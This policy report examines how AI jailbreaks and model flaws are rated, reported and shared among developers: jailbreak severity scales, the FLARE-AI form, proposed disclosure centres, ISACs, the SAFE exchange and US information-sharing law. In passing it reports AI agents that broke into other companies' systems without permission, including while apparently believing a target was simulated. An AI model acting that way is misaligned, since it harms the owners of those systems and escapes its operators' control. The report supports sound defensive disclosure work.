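DeepSeek and CERT/CC had no common way to describe how serious the jailbreaks were. CERT/CC called them low in severity on their own but warned that a motivated attacker could use them for various malicious purposes. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that such disagreements are common. FAR.AI tests models for many of the large developers. He reports that developers listen to its findings but contest the severity, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act.

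In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It resembles CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale covers the capabilities an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy.

Anthropic had published a draft scale with similar dimensions in early July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). It first proposed a common scale on 30 June, when it announced the return of its Fable 5 model after a suspension under export controls (Resilient Cyber, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*). It wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss the risk of a jailbreak in consistent terms.

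Anthropic's draft rates four things:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

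The sum of the four ratings determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0, whatever its other ratings. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to fix, which would apply to many-shot jailbreaking if it helped with a cyberattack.

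Anthropic illustrated the draft with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been considerable. If someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell today, the gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak is at level 0 even though the model does the same thing.

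Under a scale like this, a jailbreak's score on one model is a poor guide to its score on another. Suppose the same prompt jailbreaks two models. The first can then find vulnerabilities that only top experts would notice, while the second finds nothing that a free scanner would miss. The jailbreak could receive a high score on the first model and would be at level 0 on the second. A developer with a strong model would therefore be wrong to dismiss a notice because the sender had given the jailbreak a low score. Safeguards also vary in strength between developers, as FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

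The score's discoverability rating is still useful to recipients because it depends mainly on the technique, so a jailbreak that is easy to find for one model will often be easy to find for another. If senders published the four ratings as well as the level, recipients could keep the discoverability rating and work out the capability gain themselves.

In Anthropic's draft, breadth means the number of tasks, not models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays people for finding jailbreaks, scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10, with up to four points for how many suppliers and models it affects. The other six are split equally between how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the resulting answers are. A high score on this scale gives other developers a better reason to test their models, although it can't show whether a particular untested model is vulnerable.

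### The load on the CVE system

Assigners issued about 20,000 CVE identifiers in 2019, or about 55 a day, and Spring and colleagues expected model flaws to add no more than several hundred a year. They made this forecast before chatbots became popular, and the number could be higher if each affected model got its own identifier. In that case, 200 jailbreaks a year that each worked on eight chatbots would produce 1,600 records, or 8% of the 2019 total.

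The greater difficulty would be that each record requires someone to test each model instead of looking up a version number. Spring and colleagues' reasoning implies that most model flaws would probably have CVSS scores above 9, so security teams would have to divide their attention between these slow, uncertain cases and the most serious software vulnerabilities. If the scores turned out to be exaggerated, the teams might learn to ignore them.

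Fewer suppliers might also receive a direct notice when demand is heavy. The CVE Program has assigners of last resort, which handle cases that no other assigner takes. When resources are short, they may skip notifying suppliers that are not assigners themselves, and may not publish an advisory. An AI developer that is not an assigner might then first learn about a flaw in its model from the public CVE list, at the same time as attackers. It could reduce this risk by becoming an assigner, which would also give it the first chance to evaluate reports about its own models.

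## A proposed centre for routing AI flaw reports

CVE excludes most failures that have no security impact, and CERT/CC's staff have to work out which suppliers to contact. Since 2024, overlapping groups of researchers have proposed a separate system for AI. An outsider who finds a flaw would file one report, and a central body would send it to every developer that might have the same flaw. Part of this system now exists as a public demonstration.

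### From a flaw record to a working form

Cattell and colleagues proposed a counterpart to CVE called Common Flaws and Exposures. It assesses each model against its model card, the document in which a developer describes the model. The card must state the model's intent (what it is for, with measurable targets where possible) and its scope, including known defects that the developer does not expect to fix within a year. A reporter submits inputs and outputs that appear to contradict the card. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer would not show the reporter. The researchers tried the process with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in 2024.

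This procedure settles a dispute between one reporter and one developer. It has no step for telling a second developer, and its standard makes such a step awkward because the same output can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive model card for Llama 2 with the card for a model that other companies are meant to build on, in which Mistral promises very little.

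*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers, rewards for finding flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would send each report to the affected developers, data providers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, turned the standard report into an online form that can send a report to several recipients at once. The reporter chooses the recipients. Unlike the proposed Center, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default and does not set embargoes or settle disputes, so organisations such as CERT/CC have to handle the remaining coordination.

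### Evidence that reports stop at one company

Some researchers who find a flaw tell only one developer, and many tell nobody, according to Longpre and Appel. To find out why, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems. Four were for a single developer's products (one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI), and most of the others belonged to security organisations or incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only two included a question about whether the flaw was already public. Recipients said they needed that information to set priorities.

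Eight of the 12 forms, including three of the four developer forms, had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. But there was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, so a reporter who wants several companies to know has to notify each one. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filing the same report with a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

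The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They included 14 academics and nine people from AI developers, mostly in North America and Europe. Neither the experts nor the 12 systems were a random sample. The research is good evidence that the channels are inconsistent, but it does not measure how many flaws go unreported.

Even a direct report may get no useful reply. Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* with Gleave, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. His email included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated response.

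### Legal protection for outside researchers

A developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, both of which a researcher may need to find a flaw. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the developer's published rules for testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the protection should also cover punitive account bans, which can end a research project even without a lawsuit.

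This protection matters more when a flaw affects several developers. A researcher who tests six companies' models and reports to all six gives each company evidence that they may have breached its terms, so reporting to one company or none is safer for the researcher.

Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign such an agreement. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that the terms do not clearly allow a participant to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, and they want an explicit exception for this. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no confidentiality agreement and already lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

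A developer that offers researchers no safe harbour may also get no warning before they publish flaws in its own systems. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, allows staff to publish without first notifying such a developer.

### Filling in the form

Suppose a pharmacist in Cardiff asks Alder's and Birch's chatbots 200 questions about medicine doses for children, first in Welsh and then in English. Alder's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 24 of its Welsh answers, and Birch's does so in 15. In English, each makes one such mistake.

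FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and accepts nothing further, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The pharmacist answers no to all three, so hers is a hazard report. The main remaining fields are as follows.

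| Field | The pharmacist's entry | Use to a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Her email address (optional) | Asking follow-up questions |
| System | Alder's and Birch's chatbots, with the model version, how she reached it, and her country | Identifying the product |
| Time and session | Test dates and conversation identifiers | Finding the conversations in company logs |
| Type of flaw | Misinformation | Choosing the team to handle it |
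| Harm | Physical injury, with separate ratings for one person and for society | Judging urgency |
| People affected | Welsh-speaking families | Judging who is exposed |
| Description and evidence | A summary and the transcripts | Seeing the symptom |
| Steps to reproduce | All 200 questions in both languages | Testing another model |
| Frequency | 24 and 15 in 200 in Welsh, 1 in 200 in English | Separating a pattern from a stray mistake |
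| Possible policy violation | Each company's rules on health advice | Deciding whether it counts as a flaw |
| Responsible factors | "Perhaps no Welsh in the safety training" | Looking for the cause |
| Disclosure plans | Not yet public; she will publish in 60 days | Agreeing on a deadline |

Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted a short form, while developers wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, the form requires only six items: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. The flaw's frequency and the steps to reproduce it are optional, though another developer needs both to compare its own model with the reported system.

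### One report's route through a centre

The centre in this example combines the various proposals. After the pharmacist submits her report, the centre's staff repeat a sample of her questions on both models. In Cattell and colleagues' proposal, the developer does this first check and can reject a report for three reasons: the samples do not support the reporter's claim, the behaviour is consistent with the model card, or the samples are statistically biased. With two developers involved, the centre can check the samples once for both. Birch might still object that the pharmacist chose unusually difficult questions, and the pharmacist could then appeal to the panel.

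Staff then tag the report with the two models' names and with "Welsh", "medical advice" and "physical harm". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests that recipients subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, might subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

But the pharmacist never tested the model of a third company, Cedar. If Cedar subscribes only to the names of its own models, it will not receive her report, even if its model makes the same mistakes. FLARE-AI has a similar gap because it automatically adds the developers of the models named in the report. It is designed to send flaws that affect many systems to CERT/CC for wider coordination, but someone has to recognise that a flaw affects many systems. Cedar is more likely to hear about the problem if it also subscribes to the tag "medical advice". Tags that describe the behaviour are therefore needed to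 find developers whose models may share a cause.

The centre notifies all three companies on the same day and sets a 60-day embargo. Under Longpre and Appel's proposal, it would also handle requests for more time. Transluce uses 60 days as its usual limit for security vulnerabilities, but decides case by case for behavioural flaws, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. In this case, attackers would gain little from the pharmacist's findings, while parents could use them immediately to avoid a dangerous answer. A public warning should probably come within days, even if the full test stays private until the companies have used it.

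When the embargo ends, the centre would publish the report and the companies' responses. Cattell and colleagues also propose that it keep the samples and rerun them periodically, since a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. This is an advantage over a one-off private briefing, after which nobody may check again.

### What FLARE-AI has built

Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as open-source software with a live demonstration. Anyone can complete the form and download a machine-readable report. At launch, the software could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take part. For the rest, it gave the reporter a list of suggested recipients.

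Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes.

There is no public count of the reports people have filed, and no public example of a developer fixing a model because of one. Before the launch, security researchers tested early versions of the form for usability by entering real flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. Longpre and colleagues left it to later research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster handling.

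The Disclosure Coordination Center does not appear to have opened. Stanford HAI reported in April 2025 that the center's proponents were discussing a pilot with partners. In August 2026, Gleave and Barton-Cooper were still proposing an independent clearinghouse with much the same functions, and described FLARE-AI as an early step towards it.

### Who pays and who chooses the recipients

A form is cheap to run, but a centre needs staff who can reproduce failures, negotiate embargoes and judge disputes. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that participating AI companies fund the rewards for researchers. If those companies also paid the staff, they would be funding the people who assess flaws in their systems. Fixed contributions paid in advance would reduce this conflict of interest, because a company could not cut its payment after an unwelcome decision.

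Public funding is another possibility. In June, three members of the US Congress introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create a voluntary reporting programme under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, the lead sponsor, compares the programme to NIST's existing database of software vulnerabilities. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let NIST, universities or research institutions maintain a national database of AI flaws, but it authorises no money for this. It also directs NIST only to consider policies on passing reports on, so developers could have to search the database themselves rather than be notified.

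Deciding whom to notify is hard even for a well-funded centre. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon, who advised the FLARE-AI team, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one model is not checking all the other suppliers that might share it. Under the proposal, coordinators would do this checking, but they can still miss a company, as CERT/CC may have missed Microsoft in 2025.

The centre should decide how widely to send a report based on what is in it. Cedar can run the pharmacist's 200 questions in an afternoon, and a leak would do little damage, so the centre should notify every developer with a similar chatbot. A working jailbreak for weapons advice should go to fewer developers, because each additional recipient could leak it.

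### Stored flaws and worthless reports

A centre that holds reports of many unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, and it is designed to send technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. But the recipients still keep copies, and a centre can't manage an embargo without records of its own. The centre could limit the damage from a break-in by keeping the most dangerous material elsewhere. Transluce's policy, for example, allows its staff to withhold some attack prompts and details that could help someone make a weapon.

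Easy reporting could also attract many poor submissions, a problem software companies already have with reports written by AI. In July 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) described how GitHub had split its reward programme into a public and a private scheme. *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (TechSpot, 2026) reported complaints from the security firm Bynario that Apple's new reward policy had delayed the firm's reports of dozens of vulnerabilities. By October, Google had frozen rewards for open-source software, a decision that *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) linked to the large number of poor AI-written reports.

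Sending each report to many developers would multiply the work of rejecting worthless ones. If 1,000 reports arrive in a week, 950 of them worthless, and each goes to ten developers, the developers have to reject 9,500 copies between them. A centre that checked reports first would have to reject only 950. This is a strong reason for the centre to have staff, rather than just a form that forwards everything.

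Software can do some of the checking. Cattell and colleagues propose automatically rerunning a reporter's samples to see whether the behaviour occurs, and researchers who advised the FLARE-AI team suggested detecting reports that differ only slightly in wording. These checks would catch invented and duplicate reports, but not reports of real behaviour that is too trivial to matter. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose verifying the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. That would discourage spam, but it conflicts with the anonymity that FLARE-AI offers to reporters who fear retaliation.

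### When developers disagree about what counts as a flaw

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The amendment in Congress uses almost the same words. Including implicit policies makes the definition broad enough to cover problems that nobody has written a rule about, but it also gives developers plenty of room to dispute what counts as a flaw.

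Cattell and colleagues' reliance on model cards is more precise, but it lets each developer write its own standard. Suppose Alder promises safe health information in its card, while Birch states in its own that the model is not for medical use. By these standards, the pharmacist has found a flaw in Alder's model but not in Birch's, although Birch's customers ask the model about medicines every day. Cattell and colleagues anticipated this problem with a "common use" clause, which would extend a card to any use that passes a threshold, such as a certain share of users, but they did not specify the threshold.

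The centre can send notices before settling the argument, so that a dispute over terminology does not delay them. It can tell Birch that its model recommended dangerous doses in 15 of 200 answers, and Birch can investigate the result even if it disputes the word "flaw". The centre needs a ruling only if it publishes a record that names Birch's model as defective.

### What an outsider can diagnose

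Reporters enter their diagnosis in the form's "responsible factors" field, which the designers made compatible with the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses. Academic researchers who reviewed the form questioned whether reporters could fill in this field. An outsider usually can't tell whether a problem comes from the training data, the feedback used in training or the developer's standing instructions, especially when the model is available only as an online service. The researchers suggested making the field optional and asking for a best guess.

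The pharmacist guessed that the safety training contained no Welsh. But Alder might have a filter that works only in English, or the model might misunderstand Welsh words for quantities. She can narrow the possibilities by asking the same questions in Irish, or by asking the model to translate doses without giving advice. If it translates them perfectly, it is less likely to be misunderstanding the quantities. She still can't distinguish a gap in the training data from a weak filter unless she can see inside Alder's system.

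Alder can search its training data for Welsh and test the model with the filter switched off. If it finds the gap, Birch and Cedar need to know so that they can check for other missing languages that the pharmacist never tried. The three proposals focus on getting the outsider's report to developers, and none includes a step for a developer to send its diagnosis to the report's other recipients. Gleave and Barton-Cooper come closest, proposing a clearinghouse that would help companies share remedies and data for training filters. A remedy can be useful without a diagnosis, but Birch could add Alder's Welsh examples to its filter and still have the same gap in Breton.

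A centre could fill this gap by sending each developer a second form when it closes a report, with three questions: what caused the behaviour, how another company could check for the same cause, and whether the centre may pass the answer on. Developers might refuse to answer for commercial reasons.

Some failures would never reach the centre through outsiders, who cannot see them. For example, no user could have seen that Anthropic's and OpenAI's graders had access to their models' reasoning. FLARE-AI accepts reports from anyone, so either company could have filed one, but a developer that wants to tell its competitors about a mistake in its own training can already do so without filing a report.

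## Information-sharing centres for AI and the legal protection they need

Before one developer can write to another about a mistake, it has to know whom to contact, agree on who else may read the message, and persuade its lawyers to approve it. Banks, hospitals and retailers leave much of this work to standing organisations called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The US government has planned an ISAC for AI since July 2025, and an alliance of technology companies proposed a different kind of exchange in August 2026. There is no public sign that either had opened by early December.

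### How an ISAC handles a report

Suppose thieves email a bank's staff a new kind of fake invoice. The bank sends a copy and the sender's address to the banking ISAC, where analysts check the report and compare it with others. If the bank has asked for anonymity, they remove anything that would identify it. They then send the other members an alert with the address to block, and another bank can update its email filter that morning.

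Each alert carries a label showing how far recipients may pass it on. Many ISACs use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Recipients can share amber information inside their organisation and with clients who need it, though a stricter version excludes clients. Green information can circulate among security professionals but not in public, and clear information can go to anyone.

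A label can prevent a warning from reaching the people who could act on it. If Meta had received news of Whisper Leak under the stricter amber label, it could not have told Groq and Lambda, which hosted its models and controlled how the models sent answers.

Anonymity also protects a bank better than it would protect an AI developer. An anonymous report in a centre with 3,000 member banks could have come from almost any of them. If a centre had six frontier developers as members, each recipient would have only five candidates to consider, and a description of the training method might identify the sender. Analysts could delete the description, but recipients might need it to look for the same cause.

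### Members who take without giving

Members can usually read an ISAC's alerts even if they contribute none. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled the incentive this creates in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their economic model, companies that share information can reach the same level of security for less money. But unless something rewards them for contributing, each tries to use the others' information while withholding its own, and they invest too little in security.

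Leaders of the health, finance, and retail and hospitality ISACs describe a milder version of the problem. In a discussion covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), they were still trying to persuade members to share more than they found comfortable. Denise Anderson, who heads the health ISAC, recalled that in the finance ISAC's early days, banks did not want their names on what they shared, which discouraged others. The finance ISAC made sharing easier, and members contributed more once they could see who was contributing.

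Anonymity may help a nervous company send its first report, but Anderson's account suggests that it also hides the example that would encourage others to report. An AI centre could withhold the sender's name from each report and still show members how many reports each company had sent that year, which would also expose any company that had sent none.

The leaders also saw helping weaker members as part of the job. In 2012, Iran-linked hackers attacking US banks mistakenly hit a small Midwestern bank with the same name as a large institution, and other members of the finance ISAC sent staff to help it restart. Frontier developers are less likely to help each other this way, because they are close rivals and each gains customers when another has problems.

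All of this comes from people with an interest in their centres' success. They gave no figures for how many members contribute or how many attacks the alerts prevent, so their experience is a better guide to what makes companies willing to share than to how much ISACs achieve.

### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration proposed an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The job of setting it up fell to the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The AI-ISAC's stated purpose was to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as water, finance and healthcare. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

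By February 2026 the plan was at the draft memo stage. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that officials were still considering several ways to divide leadership between government and industry. Andersen did not want the centre to duplicate what private groups already did, and he wanted it done well enough that companies would not feel the need to set up a parallel group.

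Since then, the White House has announced two other bodies with overlapping tasks. On 14 July it launched a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities with AI (Law360, *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services. The clearinghouse could help a power company fix a vulnerability that an AI model has found in its software. It does not appear to be designed for telling one developer about a weakness in another's model.

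In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible role. CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force when Geller returned to the subject a month later. The government may still be discussing the AI-ISAC internally, but the official who had been giving updates on it works for CISA, which the White House seems to have left out of its newest AI security project.

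### Whether AI needs a centre of its own

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, argued against a new body in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published soon after the Action Plan. It reasoned that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that no separate ISAC exists for phishing or malware. Existing centres look at all the threats to their members and know how their industries work. There were already IT-ISAC forums for AI-related threats and trusted procedures for exchanging sensitive information with the government. Officials could immediately share any intelligence they had about such threats.

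IT-ISAC would have to compete with a new centre for attention and money, but its argument is strong for attacks that use AI. A hospital that receives a convincing fake phone call needs advice suited to hospitals, whichever model produced the voice.

The argument is weaker for defects in the models. A few companies make the most capable models and could investigate a defect that several of them share, whereas phishing has no manufacturer. These companies would need a place to compare training methods and test results, which a hospital's security staff would rarely need to see. The best reason for a new centre is therefore to let developers exchange diagnoses. The Action Plan's wording instead emphasises getting threat information to infrastructure operators, and an AI-ISAC could do that well without helping one developer check its models for another's mistake.

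### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Industry began planning its own exchange without waiting for the government. On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, the chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open security tools for AI. The alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August. Contributors from NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

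The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a group that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, make sure affected organisations hear about them, and look for recurring failures. Under its draft principles, analysis should focus on learning, not blame. Reviews should cover the model and everything around it, including safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. Recommendations should rest on evidence, and organisations should be able to verify that they have carried them out. No single company or part of the industry should control the findings, and the same process should apply to open and proprietary systems.

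Under SAFE, members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a company would have to report an incident even if its model believed the target was simulated. Anthropic had offered that belief as an explanation for its own incidents.

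Near misses could be especially valuable to share because the public rarely hears about them, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. When an agent tests a boundary and fails, there is no victim to complain, but the attempt may reveal a pattern of behaviour that other companies should look for.

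The draft would require members to preserve the evidence behind each incident, including prompts, tool use, configurations, permissions and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Reviewers would ask whether a cloud, testing, data or tool supplier had undermined a precaution the developer relied on. At Irregular, they would have found the open internet connection this way. For incidents of that kind, THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible recommendations such as blocking network access by default, having an independent party check the isolation, and stopping an agent automatically when its permitted targets are unclear.

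Even so, the draft leaves out much of what developers might need to tell each other. The events it requires developers to report involve unauthorised access or exposed information. If a grader sees a model's chain of thought by mistake, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, nobody's system or data is affected. SAFE might learn of such an error while investigating a later break-in, but the developer would probably have no duty to report it beforehand.

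### What SAFE's deadlines would have changed

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported the following timetable.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate |
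| 90 days | Report on repairs |

These deadlines would have made little difference to the fastest responses that summer. Anthropic identified three incidents by Friday 24 July, so a report to SAFE would have been due the following Thursday. Anthropic had already notified Irregular on the Monday, and it published its account at about the time of the deadline. The UK AI Security Institute noticed its incident on Tuesday 28 July and told OpenAI four business days later, on Monday 3 August, although the duty to notify affected organisations as soon as possible might have led it to do so earlier.

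The greatest benefit might have come in May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw some of its models' unauthorised activity. If that counted as a near miss and the team had recognised it on 26 May, SAFE would have received a report by 1 June, more than seven weeks before Anthropic began its own search. But a deadline for outside reports would not have fixed OpenAI's failure to pass the information to the right leaders, or helped with Anthropic's January incident, which nobody noticed until August.

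SAFE would also need a rule for what to do after the first report of a failure. Members must notify only the organisations an incident has affected, such as Hugging Face. Other developers would benefit mainly from recommendations based on recurring failures, which can't be written until a failure has happened more than once. Anthropic found its incidents because it heard about a single case at another company. SAFE could achieve the same effect by sending every developer a short alert after a serious first report, with the symptom and any known cause, while analysts continued to investigate.

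### Who has joined, and whether SAFE has started

The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Microsoft was a founding member, and Tom's Hardware also listed SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. Amazon joined on the day of the SAFE proposal. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Mistral among the members contributing tools. Joining the alliance does not commit a company to reporting incidents under SAFE, which is still a draft.

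The alliance therefore reaches Mistral and the makers of Grok, which the Frontier Model Forum does not, but it lacks three of the Forum's founders. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups and could in principle pass a warning from one to the other, if the Forum's confidentiality terms allowed it. The most serious incidents of the summer involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so without those companies SAFE would depend on victims and suppliers to report such incidents. Muncaster (2026) found no clear reason for the three companies' absence in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*.

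NVIDIA's leading role may have been part of the difficulty, because the company sells chips to many AI developers and publishes models that compete with theirs. On 2 September the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over the alliance's governance. At that time SAFE was still a proposal open for comment, and no later announcement shows that it has begun to accept reports.

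The alliance says it modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others confidentially report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and a US regulation stops the aviation authority from using them to punish anyone, unless they involve an accident or a crime. Axios reported that SAFE has no comparable protection for companies that submit reports. NVIDIA's deputy security chief said there had been very little pushback, but companies have not yet had to send a report that could embarrass them.

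### What competition law allows

Competition law does not forbid rivals from talking about safety. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Regulators worry about information exchanges that help companies coordinate prices, output or future plans. In a 2014 joint policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise such concerns. They reasoned that the information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

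Alder's notice to Birch about its faulty grader would be fairly safe if it described the error, the symptoms and a test. The legal risk would rise if Alder added that it was delaying its next coding model until October, since Birch could use the date to plan its own launch or raise its prices in the meantime. If the two companies then agreed not to release coding models before October, a regulator might see this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if both were acting out of concern for safety.

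That distinction is awkward for AI because the most important response to a notice may be to delay a product. To reduce the risk, each recipient can decide separately whether to delay, and a centre can keep release dates, prices and customer names out of its reports. A centre also needs fair admission rules, because rivals that shut a competitor out of something it needs may be accused of trying to weaken it. The Forum spent about a year on legal and technical questions before its members signed their agreement, so a smaller developer may understandably choose to say nothing rather than pay for similar advice.

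### What the 2015 Act protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this uncertainty for the information it covers. A company may share a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure with other companies or the federal government, even if another law would forbid it. The Act protects the company from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. It also exempts the exchange from competition law, but does not exempt price-fixing or swapping customer lists or future business plans. The company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, which could take a lot of work if the evidence is long transcripts from real users.

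Information that a company gives the federal government under the Act gets further protection. The public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests, and sharing it does not forfeit trade secret protection or legal privilege. Governments generally cannot use it to take enforcement action against lawful activities. The Act also states that it creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning, so a developer could ignore a protected notice without breaching the Act.

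In early December 2026 the Act was in force but close to expiry. A short-term spending measure had moved its end date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Congress had already let the Act lapse twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), which still gave the same end date on 23 November. Business groups wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). But the Senate was deadlocked because Rand Paul, who chairs its homeland security committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

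Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected if the Act lapses. However, a notice that would have been protected if sent on 10 December would not be protected if sent on 12 December, unless Congress had renewed the Act by then. Repeated short extensions also make it hard to set up a centre that relies on the Act, because lawyers have to draft membership terms that will still work if the protection ends.

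### Whether the Act covers a jailbreak or a training error

Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computer systems, and its text does not mention AI models. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. This definition excludes conduct that breaks only a consumer product's terms of service. A cyber threat indicator can describe, among other things, a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. But the Act defines security controls as measures that protect information systems and their data.

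The table applies these definitions to failures that AI developers might want to share. It is an interpretation of the text and does not report any court rulings.

| Finding | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Almost certainly | Someone's system and data were the target |
| A prompt that makes an assistant reveal a customer's files | Probably | It defeats a control that protects confidential data |
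| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon | Unclear | The danger is to people, and the system may be unharmed |
| An open connection in a supposedly sealed test | Unclear | It is a weakness in a procedure, but it arose from a mistake |
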